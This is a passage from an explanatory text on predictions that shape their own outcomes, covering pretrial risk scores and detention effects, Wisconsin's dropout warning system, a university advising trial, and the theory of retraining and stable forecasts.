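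A local rule turns the scores into a recommendation, which judges are free to ignore. A judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, set cash bail, or refuse release. Defendants given cash bail often stay in jail because they do not pay it. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports that this happened to 34% of felony defendants in the 75 largest counties in 2009, while judges refused release outright to only 4%.

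### Outcomes that jail hides

A pretrial risk score predicts what a person would do if released. Someone in jail can't forget a court date or commit a burglary, so nobody ever finds out whether the score was right about them.

Suppose 100 people have the same score. Judges release 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 miss a court date. Of the 40 they detain, 16 would have missed one if released.

| How a developer treats the 40 people in jail | Estimated rate of missed court |
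|---|---|
| Counts them as never missing court | 12% |
| Leaves them out | 20% |
| Knows what they would have done | 28% |

The first method repeats the mistake with the asthma patients, because it attributes the effect of the intervention to the person. The second is right only if the people in jail resemble the people released. Those in jail may be riskier, if judges noticed warning signs that the data do not record, or they may just be poorer. Among people facing minor charges in Harris County, Texas, about 30% of those from the wealthiest ZIP codes stayed in jail, compared with 60–70% of those from the poorest.

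Detention can also affect validation. If judges detain most of the people who would have missed court, the people they release will be more alike, and the score will seem worse at telling them apart. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that the score was fairly good at predicting new arrests but poor at predicting missed court dates, and that it worked better for white people than for Native Americans. Detention may have contributed to the poor result for missed court dates, but the score may also be bad at predicting them.

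Courts can observe some of the missing outcomes when they release more people. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people without bail after arrests for low-level offences. The programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the people the programme kept out of jail would therefore have neither missed court nor been rearrested before trial, the outcomes a pretrial score predicts, though the result offers little evidence about people facing serious charges.

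### What happens after detention

Jail can also change what people do later. Someone in jail may lose a job after missing a week of work, or a place in a shelter after missing curfew. Pleading guilty is often the quickest way to get out, because the court may count the days already served as the whole sentence.

Comparing detained people with released people would exaggerate these effects, since judges try to detain those most likely to offend. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) avoids this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to bail judges, some of whom are stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge detains 600 of 1,000 people and a lenient one detains 400 of 1,000 similar people. If 528 of the first group and 500 of the second are convicted, the 200 extra detentions produced 28 extra convictions,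 an effect of 14 percentage points.

The method requires that the bail judge affects later events only through detention, which is plausible when a different judge handles the trial. It also requires that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would release. The table gives Dobbie and Yang's summary of the results for more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami.

| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points | Within the period a pretrial score covers? |
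|---|---|---|
| Missing a court date | −15.6 | Yes |
| Rearrest before the case ends | −18.9 | Yes |
| Conviction | +14 | No |
| Rearrest after the case ends | +12.1 | No |
| Having a formal job three to four years later | −9.4 | No |

Detention looks successful in the period the score covers because it reduces rearrests, but it increases them later. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that the later increase offset the earlier decrease, leaving no net effect on future crime. They suggest that a conviction makes it harder to find formal work, which may lead to crime. The changes in rearrests in the two periods cannot simply be added, since police may arrest the same person in both.

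They put the net cost to society of detaining a typical defendant in their comparison at between $55,143 and $99,124. This leaves out the defendant's loss of freedom, which would raise the estimate, and any crime that the threat of jail deters among other people, which would lower it. The estimates apply only to defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain. These defendants made up about 13% of the sample and more often faced minor, nonviolent charges. The effects could be quite different for someone whom every judge would detain.

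Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied 380,689 cases in Harris County involving misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime. They counted people as detained if they had not posted bail within seven days, and compared detained and released people who had the same bail amount and similar charges, criminal records and neighbourhoods. Those detained were 25% more likely to be convicted. Eighteen months after the bail hearing, they had 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanour charges.

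In Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson's 2016 draft, detained people had fewer new misdemeanour charges than released people for the first 19 days, but significantly more by day 30. Half of the detained people had a judgment within three days, while the median for those who posted bail was 125 days. This timing matters when checking a score, because a new charge in the fourth week would usually fall within a released person's pretrial period but after a detained person's case had closed.

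The evidence that detention leads to more convictions is stronger than the evidence that it leads to more crime. Heaton and colleagues also used a natural experiment, which relied on friends and relatives finding it easier to bring bail money at a weekend. Among people with a Thursday hearing, 44.2% got out, compared with 40.6% of those with a Tuesday hearing, although the two groups had almost identical bail amounts and records. This comparison confirmed that detention leads to more convictions. For later felonies it estimated a 15% increase, but the margin of error ran from a 59% decrease to a 219% increase, which is too wide to be useful.

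The figures of 30% and 20% therefore depend on the statistical adjustments. Two people with the same bail and postal district can still differ in whether they have a relative willing to pay, and such a relative may also help them stay out of trouble. New charges are also an imperfect measure of crime. Heaton and colleagues point out that prosecutors may pursue a doubtful case against someone with a previous conviction but drop a similar one against someone without a record.

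Studies elsewhere also disagree about crime. Dobbie and Yang describe research on New York felony cases in which the early decrease in crime and the later increase partly cancelled out, much as they did in Philadelphia and Miami. Another study, of Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, found that setting cash bail raised new offending by 0.7 percentage points a year and had almost no effect on missed court dates.

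### Can a risk score produce the crime it predicts?

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that it can. They imagine Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, who faces a drug charge and gets a high risk score. Because of the score, the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. A cellmate extorts money from Tyler, who joins a gang for protection and kills a man in a robbery within six months of leaving prison. The score looks correct, but Tyler might never have killed anyone if he had been given probation.

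The argument is that the score affects the sentence, and the sentence affects later behaviour. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer it as proof that such cases are possible and do not claim to have found one. They worry mainly that the usual way of validating a score, by comparing predictions with later offences, would count the prediction about Tyler as a success.

They also show how a trait that doesn't itself affect reoffending can come to predict it. Suppose 30% of both men and women reoffend after probation, and 50% after prison. Judges wrongly believe that men are more dangerous, and send 60 of 100 men to prison but only 20 of 100 women. Then 42 of the men and 34 of the women reoffend, so a developer who fits a score to these records will rate men as riskier. If judges follow the score and imprison all the men and none of the women, 50 men and 30 women will reoffend. The score then separates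 the groups better than before, just as the cancer model's predictions improved as patients died.

Comparing men and women who got the same sentence would expose the error in this example, because the difference would disappear. The comparison is harder with real records, because judges may have had good reasons for sending particular people to prison that the data don't include. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no risk tool whose developers separated out the effect of the sentence this way. The makers of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, drew heavily on an earlier British score whose developers said they had not allowed for this effect.

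The argument applies more directly to sentencing scores like COMPAS than to pretrial scores. A sentencing score predicts offences after release, so prison can make the prediction come true. A pretrial score predicts behaviour only until the case ends, and someone who stays in jail until then cannot fulfil it. Detention could still make the prediction come true if someone loses a job during a week in jail, gets out on bail and steals something before the trial. Any harm that detention causes after the case ends is outside the prediction and does not affect the score's accuracy.

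*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes differences between people that a pretrial score cannot detect. Among people who are high-risk under release, some would commit a new offence only if released without bail, and others would do so whatever the judge decided. Bail prevents crime only in the first group. Among low-risk people, some would not offend either way, while others, whom Imai and colleagues call the "backlash" group, would offend only if the judge imposed bail. Tyler is the equivalent of a backlash case at sentencing. Even a perfect forecast of behaviour under release would give both low-risk groups the same score.

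### Do judges follow the score?

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen support the first link in the argument with the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors in Wisconsin accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the COMPAS score as reasons for ruling out probation. The court later said that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that it should also have asked whether a different score would have led to a different sentence. Their objection is fair, but the judge also gave two other reasons, so the case does not show that the score was decisive.

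They concede that judges often depart from scores. In the research they cite, judges report using scores more to give low-risk people milder sentences than to give high-risk people harsher ones.

New Jersey is the best-known example of a score accompanying more lenient decisions. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention fell steeply after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. But the state was also trying to rely less on cash bail, and they warn that such a tool's effect is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

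A randomised trial can separate the two. Imai and colleagues ran one in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. In a randomly chosen subset of cases, the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation when deciding on bail from the case papers. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
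| Released without bail, all cases | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Released without bail when the score favoured it | 20% | 28% |
| Released without bail when the score did not favour it | 15% | 16% |

Seeing the score made judges somewhat more lenient when it favoured release, and hardly changed their decisions when it did not. This is nearly the opposite of what happened to Tyler. Judges who saw the score still set bail against the recommendation in 46.1% of all cases, compared with 52.7% when they had not seen it.

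These results may not hold for other judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to simulate how judges' biases can change the measured effect of giving them risk scores.

In Utah, decisions changed too little to affect defendants' later lives much. The score led to about 53 more releases without bail per thousand cases. Even if all 53 people would otherwise have stayed in jail, the Philadelphia and Miami estimates would imply only about seven fewer convictions and six fewer people rearrested after their cases ended. The real effect would be smaller, because many people pay their bail and go home. The trial's figures work out to about 16% of defendants rearrested within two years when the judge had not seen the score and 17% when the judge had, a difference that could easily be due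 to chance.

Imai and colleagues found that the more weight they gave to the harm of unnecessary bail, the more often the score improved decisions. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that a low score can keep a defendant out of prison, so the influence they describe can also help defendants.

### From one case to the next score

Detention can also affect the score a person gets after a later arrest. Suppose two people face the same weak charge. One stays in jail and pleads guilty to go home, while the other goes free and the prosecutor drops the case. If police arrest both again, the PSA counts a previous conviction against only the first. The Harris County results suggest this could be common, since detention raised the chance of a conviction by 14 percentage points and of a jail sentence by 17. The PSA's score for new arrests uses both. Detention can add to a person's record without any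 difference in what the person did, just as patrols can add to a district's record of crime.

However, missed court dates also raise the score, and a person in jail cannot miss any, so detention could lower some people's later scores. The net effect depends on how many points each factor carries and how often people would have missed court if released. Palo Alto University's *Criminogenic Risk Assessment* summarises an article based on the hypothesis that contact with the justice system raises some of the risk factors used in such scores. The studies of Harris County, Philadelphia and Miami measured convictions and new arrests but not later scores, so they support only part of the link between detention and later scores.

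A higher second score overstates the risk if the person pleaded guilty only to get out of jail and is no more likely to offend than before. If the person lost a job because of the conviction and became more likely to offend as a result, the score may be accurate, but part of the risk it measures came from the earlier detention.

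## School dropout warnings: accurate predictions with little measured effect

Unlike a pretrial risk score, a school dropout warning is easy to check in every case, because the pupil either graduates or doesn't, with or without extra help from the school. Wisconsin sent schools such warnings for eleven years. They ranked pupils by risk fairly well, but researchers could not establish that the warnings helped any more pupils graduate.

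### What schools received

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. It covered all pupils in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15). REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015) reports that this was 225,000 pupils in about 1,000 schools, and that DEWS issued new predictions each August and April.

The DEWS score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates a pupil's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score means a high risk. It uses more than 40 inputs, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). These include the pupil's absences, suspensions, test results, race and family income, as well as the size and average test scores of the pupil's year group.

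Staff who logged in saw each pupil's score, a risk category of high, moderate or low, and separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. The categories depended on a cut-off of 78.5 and a margin of error, as Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains. A pupil was at high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, and at low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5. The margin was about 3 points for most pupils, so "high risk" usually meant a score below about 75.5. About 11% of pupils were rated high risk and 6% moderate risk.

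The high-risk label did not come with any particular form of help. The department recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first, and it published a guide to planning and to research on preventing dropout. But it called the score "a starting point for inquiry" and left the response to each school, which might offer tutoring, counselling or nothing. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016), co-written by the system's developer, Jared Knowles, reported that the predictions were less closely linked to interventions than they could be, and that beyond supplying data and training, the department could do little to make schools act.

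About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. The login records do not show what any school then did for a pupil.

### How well the scores ranked pupils

Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 pupils in four cohorts, starting with 2013–14. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of the high-risk ones. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

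The scores were less reliable as percentages, because pupils generally graduated more often than their scores implied. The gap was too wide to be mainly the result of successful help, which would also make pupils graduate more often than predicted. White pupils with a score of about 35 graduated roughly 80% of the time, a difference of about 45 points, and no plausible estimate of the benefit of help is close to that.

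Non-White pupils who graduated at the same 80% rate had scores of about 60. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

### Pupils on either side of the line

High-risk and low-risk pupils differ in many ways, so comparing their graduation rates cannot show whether the warnings helped. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils very close to the cut-off. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got a high-risk label, while one at 78.6 got a moderate-risk label. Pupils just above and just below the cut-off had similar attendance, family incomes and ethnic backgrounds, so which label they got was close to random. If the high-risk label led to effective help, the graduation rate should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

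| Pupils included | Number of pupils | Estimated effect of a high-risk label, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 points of the line | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
| Within 1 point (main estimate) | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2 to 11.6 |
| Within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

The estimated effect of a moderate label rather than a low one was smaller, at 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). All the estimates are positive, but each interval includes zero. Perdomo and colleagues used only districts that logged in regularly, so the uncertainty does not come from schools that never looked at the scores.

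A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. If the whole high-risk group gained that much, about 340 more pupils in each year group would graduate on time. The study had too few pupils near the line to distinguish a worthwhile benefit from none, so it does not show that DEWS failed. Confirming a benefit of 2 points would take nearly twelve times as many pupils.

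Trials elsewhere have not been much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite one that randomly assigned early warning systems to about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were often absent in those schools than in the others, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools had found the systems hard to put into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

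### What the comparison misses

The comparison measures the effect of the high-risk label, which can be much smaller than the effect of the whole system. Suppose tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 10 points, and schools give it to 60% of the pupils just inside the high-risk group and 40% of those just outside. Tutoring then raises the graduation rate by 6 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the comparison shows a benefit of only 2 points. If a school ignored the categories and worked through the list by score, or set its own cut-off as the department allowed, pupils on either side of the line would get the same help and the comparison would show no benefit.

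The comparison also leaves out pupils far from the cutoff. A pupil with a score of 30 might gain more from help than one with a score of 75, or might need far more than a school can offer. And if a school hired another counsellor because its list of high-risk pupils was long, everyone there could benefit, including the pupils in the comparison group.

The estimate combines any harm from the label with any benefit, so it doesn't show the harm separately. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a Kenosha high school, said the system made students of colour feel "separated". An effect near zero could mean that the label did nothing, or that useful help and discouragement cancelled out.

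Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test for effects on pupils away from the warning cutoff. They built one model that predicted graduation from the DEWS inputs and another that also used the DEWS score and label. If the warnings had changed who graduated, adding the score and label might have improved the predictions. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.862 and 0.863. This is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, because DEWS calculates its score from those same inputs. Two pupils with the same inputs could get different scores only because the department refitted the model each year, and those differences were small.

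### A list of schools instead of a list of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They fitted one new model using only information about schools and districts, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending, and another that added information about each pupil. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11% whom each model rated most at risk. Of the pupils chosen by the model that included pupil information, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen from school and district information alone.

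The two lists are similar because Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated by income and race, and most pupils at any one school have nearly the same predicted chance of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Raising their graduation rate from about 70% to the state average of 90% would reduce the number of dropouts statewide by about 7%.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that help would do as much good if the state chose pupils by school rather than individually. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping 1,000 pupils from either list yields 50 more graduates. This conclusion depends on pupils on both lists gaining equally. If help instead prevents one in eight dropouts, helping 1,000 pupils yields 49 more graduates from the individual list and 40 from the school list.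 The school list could also yield more graduates, since its pupils had better attendance and test scores and, Perdomo and colleagues suggest, may respond better to help. As with radiotherapy, predicting the outcome does not identify who would gain most from treatment.

Choosing by school misses some pupils who are struggling in successful schools. About 10% of the test pupils were outside the high-risk group on the school list, although the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Their schools may have more staff time to spare for them. Choosing by school does suit the kinds of help that can only go to whole schools, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their results to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

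Choosing by school would also avoid using a pupil's race. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) quotes civil-rights lawyers who argue that a government may use race only for a compelling purpose, which is hard to claim for a system with no proven benefit. The next month, Wisconsin DPI told districts it was pausing DEWS from 12 October 2023 while it explored other data tools.

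Colorado has since tried forecasting how schools will perform. WestEd's *Supporting Schools Before Students Are At Risk* (2025) describes models that use one year's data on more than 1,500 schools to predict their official performance results the next year. As with predictions about pupils, these forecasts change nothing unless someone acts on them, in this case by sending the schools money or staff.

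### When an alert goes to an adviser

A trial at eleven American universities made specific advisers responsible for acting on student data. The programme, MAAPS, was for students from low-income families and those whose parents had not been to college. According to the evaluator's final report, Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, each student had a dedicated adviser, who usually advised no more than 150 students. The adviser helped plan the student's degree, received alerts when the student went off course, and contacted the student to deal with the problem. The evaluators chose at random which students joined the programme in 2016, and the rest received only their university's usual advising.

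At Georgia State University, which led the project, 68% of the students in the programme graduated within six years, compared with 61% of the others. Almost all of the gain was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the programme and 55% without it.

There is only weak evidence that Georgia State succeeded because its alerts led to action and Wisconsin's did not. The Wisconsin estimate is so uncertain that its interval easily includes the 7-point effect found at Georgia State. The Georgia State trial also tested the advisers and the alerts together, and an adviser with a small caseload might help students without any alerts. Georgia State already used data to contact struggling students in the comparison group, so the 7 points measure the benefit of more intensive advising. The two programs were also very different, since Georgia State's involved regular contact with university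 students over six years and Wisconsin's put a label on 13-year-olds' files.

The other universities are a better comparison, because they tried to run the same programme. Across all eleven universities and 10,037 students, 70% graduated whether or not they were in the programme. Ten of the universities stopped after three years, while Georgia State continued for six. Most of the others gave students a second adviser, which confused some students, and a few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. At Georgia State, each student had only one adviser, who had better alerts but did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere.

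Chance may also have contributed to Georgia State's result. If the programme had no effect anywhere, at least one of the eleven universities would still show a difference this statistically strong about 18% of the time. But Georgia State had developed this kind of advising and ran the programme for the longest, so a real effect was most likely there.

### Accuracy when nothing changes

A dropout warning can change a pupil's chance of graduating only if someone reads it and does something they would not otherwise have done, and that action works. Otherwise, the outcome the model predicts is as likely with the warning as without it. Even recommending a specific action may not change what people do. In a large pilot study described by Liu and colleagues, randomly chosen caseworkers could use a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but they largely ignored it.

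A high-risk label that led to effective help would be a self-defeating prediction, so the model's continued accuracy is not necessarily good news. Graduation in Wisconsin seems to have remained about as predictable as before, as one would expect if the warnings had changed little. A new model that Perdomo and colleagues fitted to the same inputs reached an AUC of 0.86, equal to an early estimate for the existing model. The existing model's AUC was lower, at 0.80, which by itself might suggest that help was preventing some of the predicted dropouts.

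However, a useful amount of help would barely affect the AUC. Suppose 1,000 pupils are divided as in Wisconsin, with 110 at high risk, 60 at moderate risk and 830 at low risk, and that 70%, 83% and 97% of these groups graduate. Ranking the pupils by category gives an AUC of about 0.76. If help had raised the high-risk group's graduation rate from 65% to 70%, it would have lowered the AUC only from about 0.77 to about 0.76. If the scores had stayed calibrated, that would have been better evidence that average outcomes had not changed, but the Wisconsin scores were too low from the start of the period studied. To find out whether the warnings led to any help, the state would have needed a record of what each school did for the pupils on its list.

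## Three remedies: retraining, anticipating the response, and predicting the result of each action

Wisconsin's education department refitted its dropout model every year, and many organisations likewise retrain a model when it no longer matches the data. Retraining is one of three remedies that researchers have studied for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. A forecaster can also publish a forecast that accounts for how people will react to it, or predict what would happen under each possible action. Each method provides different information, so the choice depends on what the person using the prediction needs to know.

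### Retraining until the model stops changing

Machine-learning theory traditionally assumed that the data stayed the same whatever model people used. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, dropped this assumption. They write θ for a model's settings, such as the weight it gives to each input, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises once people use the model with those settings. D, called the distribution map, extends the response function from a single forecast to a whole population and allows the inputs to change as well as the outcomes.

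Suppose ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data therefore gives the same model.

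Suppose a video site predicts how many thousand people will watch each new film. Its model is a single number, θ, which it uses as the forecast for every film. The site displays films with higher forecasts more prominently, so the average audience is 10 + 0.5θ. Under squared error, the best single forecast for a fixed set of data is the average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.5θ. A forecast of 10 becomes 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and approaches 20. At 20 the average audience is also 20, so the model is stable.

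Retraining does not always settle on a stable model. Suppose a museum publishes a forecast of its crowds, and people stay away when the forecast is high, so that a forecast of θ thousand visitors leads to an average attendance of 10 − 1.2θ thousand. A forecast of about 4.5 thousand would be stable, because it would match the attendance it produces. But if the museum starts at 5 thousand, repeated retraining gives forecasts of 4, 5.2, 3.8, 5.5 and 3.4 thousand, and the swings keep growing.

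Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The distance from the stable model after k rounds is then at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the distance at the start. Each letter stands for a condition:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance by which someone would have to shift the cases in one set to turn it into the other. Raising the film forecast by 1 moves audiences by 0.5, so ε is 0.5.
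- β limits how much a change in one case can alter the slope of the loss, and so how hard that case pulls on the model's settings.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. A loss with this property is "strongly convex", which means that it is shaped like a bowl with no flat stretches. A small pull then moves the best model only a little.

For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The film site meets this condition, and its distance from 20 halves each round. The museum's sensitivity is 1.2, which is too high. The health service's gradual policy in the opening section had a sensitivity of exactly 1, and its corrections swung back and forth forever without growing or shrinking.

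Even when forecasts only weakly influence outcomes, retraining may never settle if the loss has the wrong shape. Suppose an outcome is either 0 or 1, and its chance of being 1 is 0.6 − 0.2θ, where θ is the forecast, so the sensitivity is only 0.2. With squared error, retraining moves a forecast of 0 to 0.6, then 0.48, then 0.504, and it settles at 0.5. With absolute error, the best forecast is whichever outcome is more likely. A forecast of 0 gives a 60% chance of a 1, so the retrained forecast is 1. That lowers the chance to 40%, so the next forecast is 0 again, and the cycle repeats. Because the sides of absolute error are straight rather than curved, a small shift in the data can move the best forecast from one end of the range to the other.

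### Thresholds, and choosing a model at random

The sensitivity condition fails whenever people act on a cut-off, because a tiny change in the forecast can then cause a large change in the outcome. For this reason, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". With a cut-off, there may be no stable model. If the response is gradual but strong enough, finding a stable model can still be as hard as a class of fixed-point problems that computer scientists consider intractable.

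They avoid this problem by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data. The health service with a threshold at 30% had no forecast that could come true, because 40% of the group fell ill at any forecast up to 30% and 20% at any forecast above it. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each year to choose between 30% and a forecast just above 30%. Illness then averages 30% over the years, and no single forecast would have done better on the pooled records. Alternating between 20% and 40% would not be stable, because a constant 30% would have had smaller errors on the same records.

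Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is convex, a forecaster can find an approximately stable mixture no matter how people respond. For a model with d settings, their method needs roughly d·log(1/e) deployments, where e is the remaining error, while earlier methods needed exponentially more. This reduction matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

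A stable mixture may be of little use to the health service. Each year's forecast is still off by about 10 percentage points, and more people fall ill than if the forecast were always 40%.

### Learning and steering

Retraining can also settle on a model that is less accurate than another the forecaster could have used. Suppose prominent films attract less predictable audiences, so the variance of audience size is 2θ. The average squared error is then the variance plus the squared gap between the forecast and the average audience, or 2θ + (10 − 0.5θ)².

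| Forecast | Average audience | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 32 | 36 |
| 18 | 19 | 36 | 37 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

A forecast of 16 gives the lowest error, although the average audience is then 18. Retraining would move the site away from this forecast, because on the data gathered at 16, a forecast of 18 seems to cut the error from 36 to 32. Once the site uses 18, films get better places, audiences become less predictable, and the error rises to 37.

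Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing the error. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. Suppose the site now forecasts 20 and switches to 16. On the current data, the switch raises the error from 40 to 56. But it also makes films less prominent, so audiences become smaller and less variable, which lowers the error by 20, to 36. The whole improvement comes from steering, not from knowing more about the audience.

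Steering can also favor exaggerated forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a smaller average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. This is because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

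Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk, even where retraining converges. In the film example, suppose forecasts range from 15 to 25 and audiences are least predictable when the forecast is 20, with a variance of 100 − (θ − 20)². Retraining from 15 still leads to 20, but the error rises from 81 to 95, then 99, and finally 100, the highest in the range.

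The site would not notice this from its own records. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that data from a model's own use are enough to check that it is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never show that a different model would have done better.

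### Publishing the forecast that will come true

A forecaster who knows how people will respond can skip retraining. The museum can solve θ = 10 − 1.2θ and publish a forecast of about 4,500 visitors, and about 4,500 will come. Retraining would instead have produced forecasts that swung further from that number each round. The 1954 fixed-point result guarantees that such a forecast exists if the response has no jumps.

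Anticipating the response is clearly appealing when readers want the number itself. A museum needs to know how many guards to hire, and visitors want to know how long the queue will be. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that, after a concert, may send so many drivers down the fastest road that it is no longer the fastest. A forecast that allowed for the drivers' reaction would serve them better.

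It is difficult to know how people will respond to a forecast, as Palacio-Vera objected to the 1954 result. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster who can simulate that response can retrain a model inside the simulation as often as necessary without affecting anyone, but the forecast is then only as good as the simulation.

Zezulka and Genin object that a forecast can come true and the outcome still be bad. They imagine that people bet on which pneumonia patients will survive, and that doctors start to follow the bets. If the forecast risk for asthma patients is low, doctors send them home, and more die than forecast. If it is high, doctors put them in intensive care, and fewer die than forecast. Only a middling forecast can come true, because it partly convinces doctors that these patients need intensive care.

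The invented figures from the pneumonia section show how choosing an accurate forecast can lead to more deaths. With intensive care, 4% of asthma patients die, and at home 20% would. Suppose the share of patients whom doctors send to intensive care rises evenly from none at a forecast of 4% to all at a forecast of 20%. The death rate is then 24% minus the forecast. A forecast of 12% is accurate, because half of the patients stay at home and 12% die overall. A forecast of 20% is far too high, because every patient gets intensive care and only 4% die. Choosing the accurate forecast would therefore lead to eight more deaths per hundred patients than choosing the forecast of 20%.

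Aiming for forecasts that come true also does not prevent harm from forecasts that already come true. If an employment office denies training to people with a high forecast risk of long-term unemployment, and they stay unemployed as a result, the forecaster sees no error to correct.

Some researchers have suggested choosing forecasts for their effects instead of their accuracy. Zezulka and Genin answer with an invented case in Graz, Austria, where caseworkers reserve training places for people at moderate risk. Modellers who want to narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects therefore label more unemployed women as being at moderate risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted and suspect they are too low. They start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men, and the gap widens again. The modellers' attempt to exploit the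 caseworkers' response has changed that response. The basic theory of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the same model always produces the same data.

The philosopher Donal Khosrowi rejects both approaches. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), he argues that correcting for a prediction's influence may lose its benefits, while welcoming the influence may let values shape models in ways that make them less credible.

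### Predicting the result of each action

Zezulka and Genin think the problem starts with what the model predicts. An ordinary forecast gives a person's risk of staying unemployed if caseworkers carry on as usual, so it mixes the outcomes with and without training according to how often similar people have been trained. It doesn't distinguish people who will probably stay unemployed whatever the office does from those who will probably stay unemployed only if it does nothing. Zezulka and Genin propose predicting the outcomes with and without training separately.

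Their main example is a dispute over a limited number of training places. "Hawks" want to give them to people at moderate risk, because they think training is wasted on the people worst off. "Doves" want to help those at highest risk first. Suppose there are 100 places and three groups of 100 people. In the past, the office trained 10% of the high-risk group, 60% of the moderate-risk group and none of the low-risk group.

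| Group | Ordinary forecast of long-term unemployment | Without training | With training | Cases that 100 places prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 58% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Moderate risk | 34% | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Low risk | 10% | 10% | 9% | 1 |

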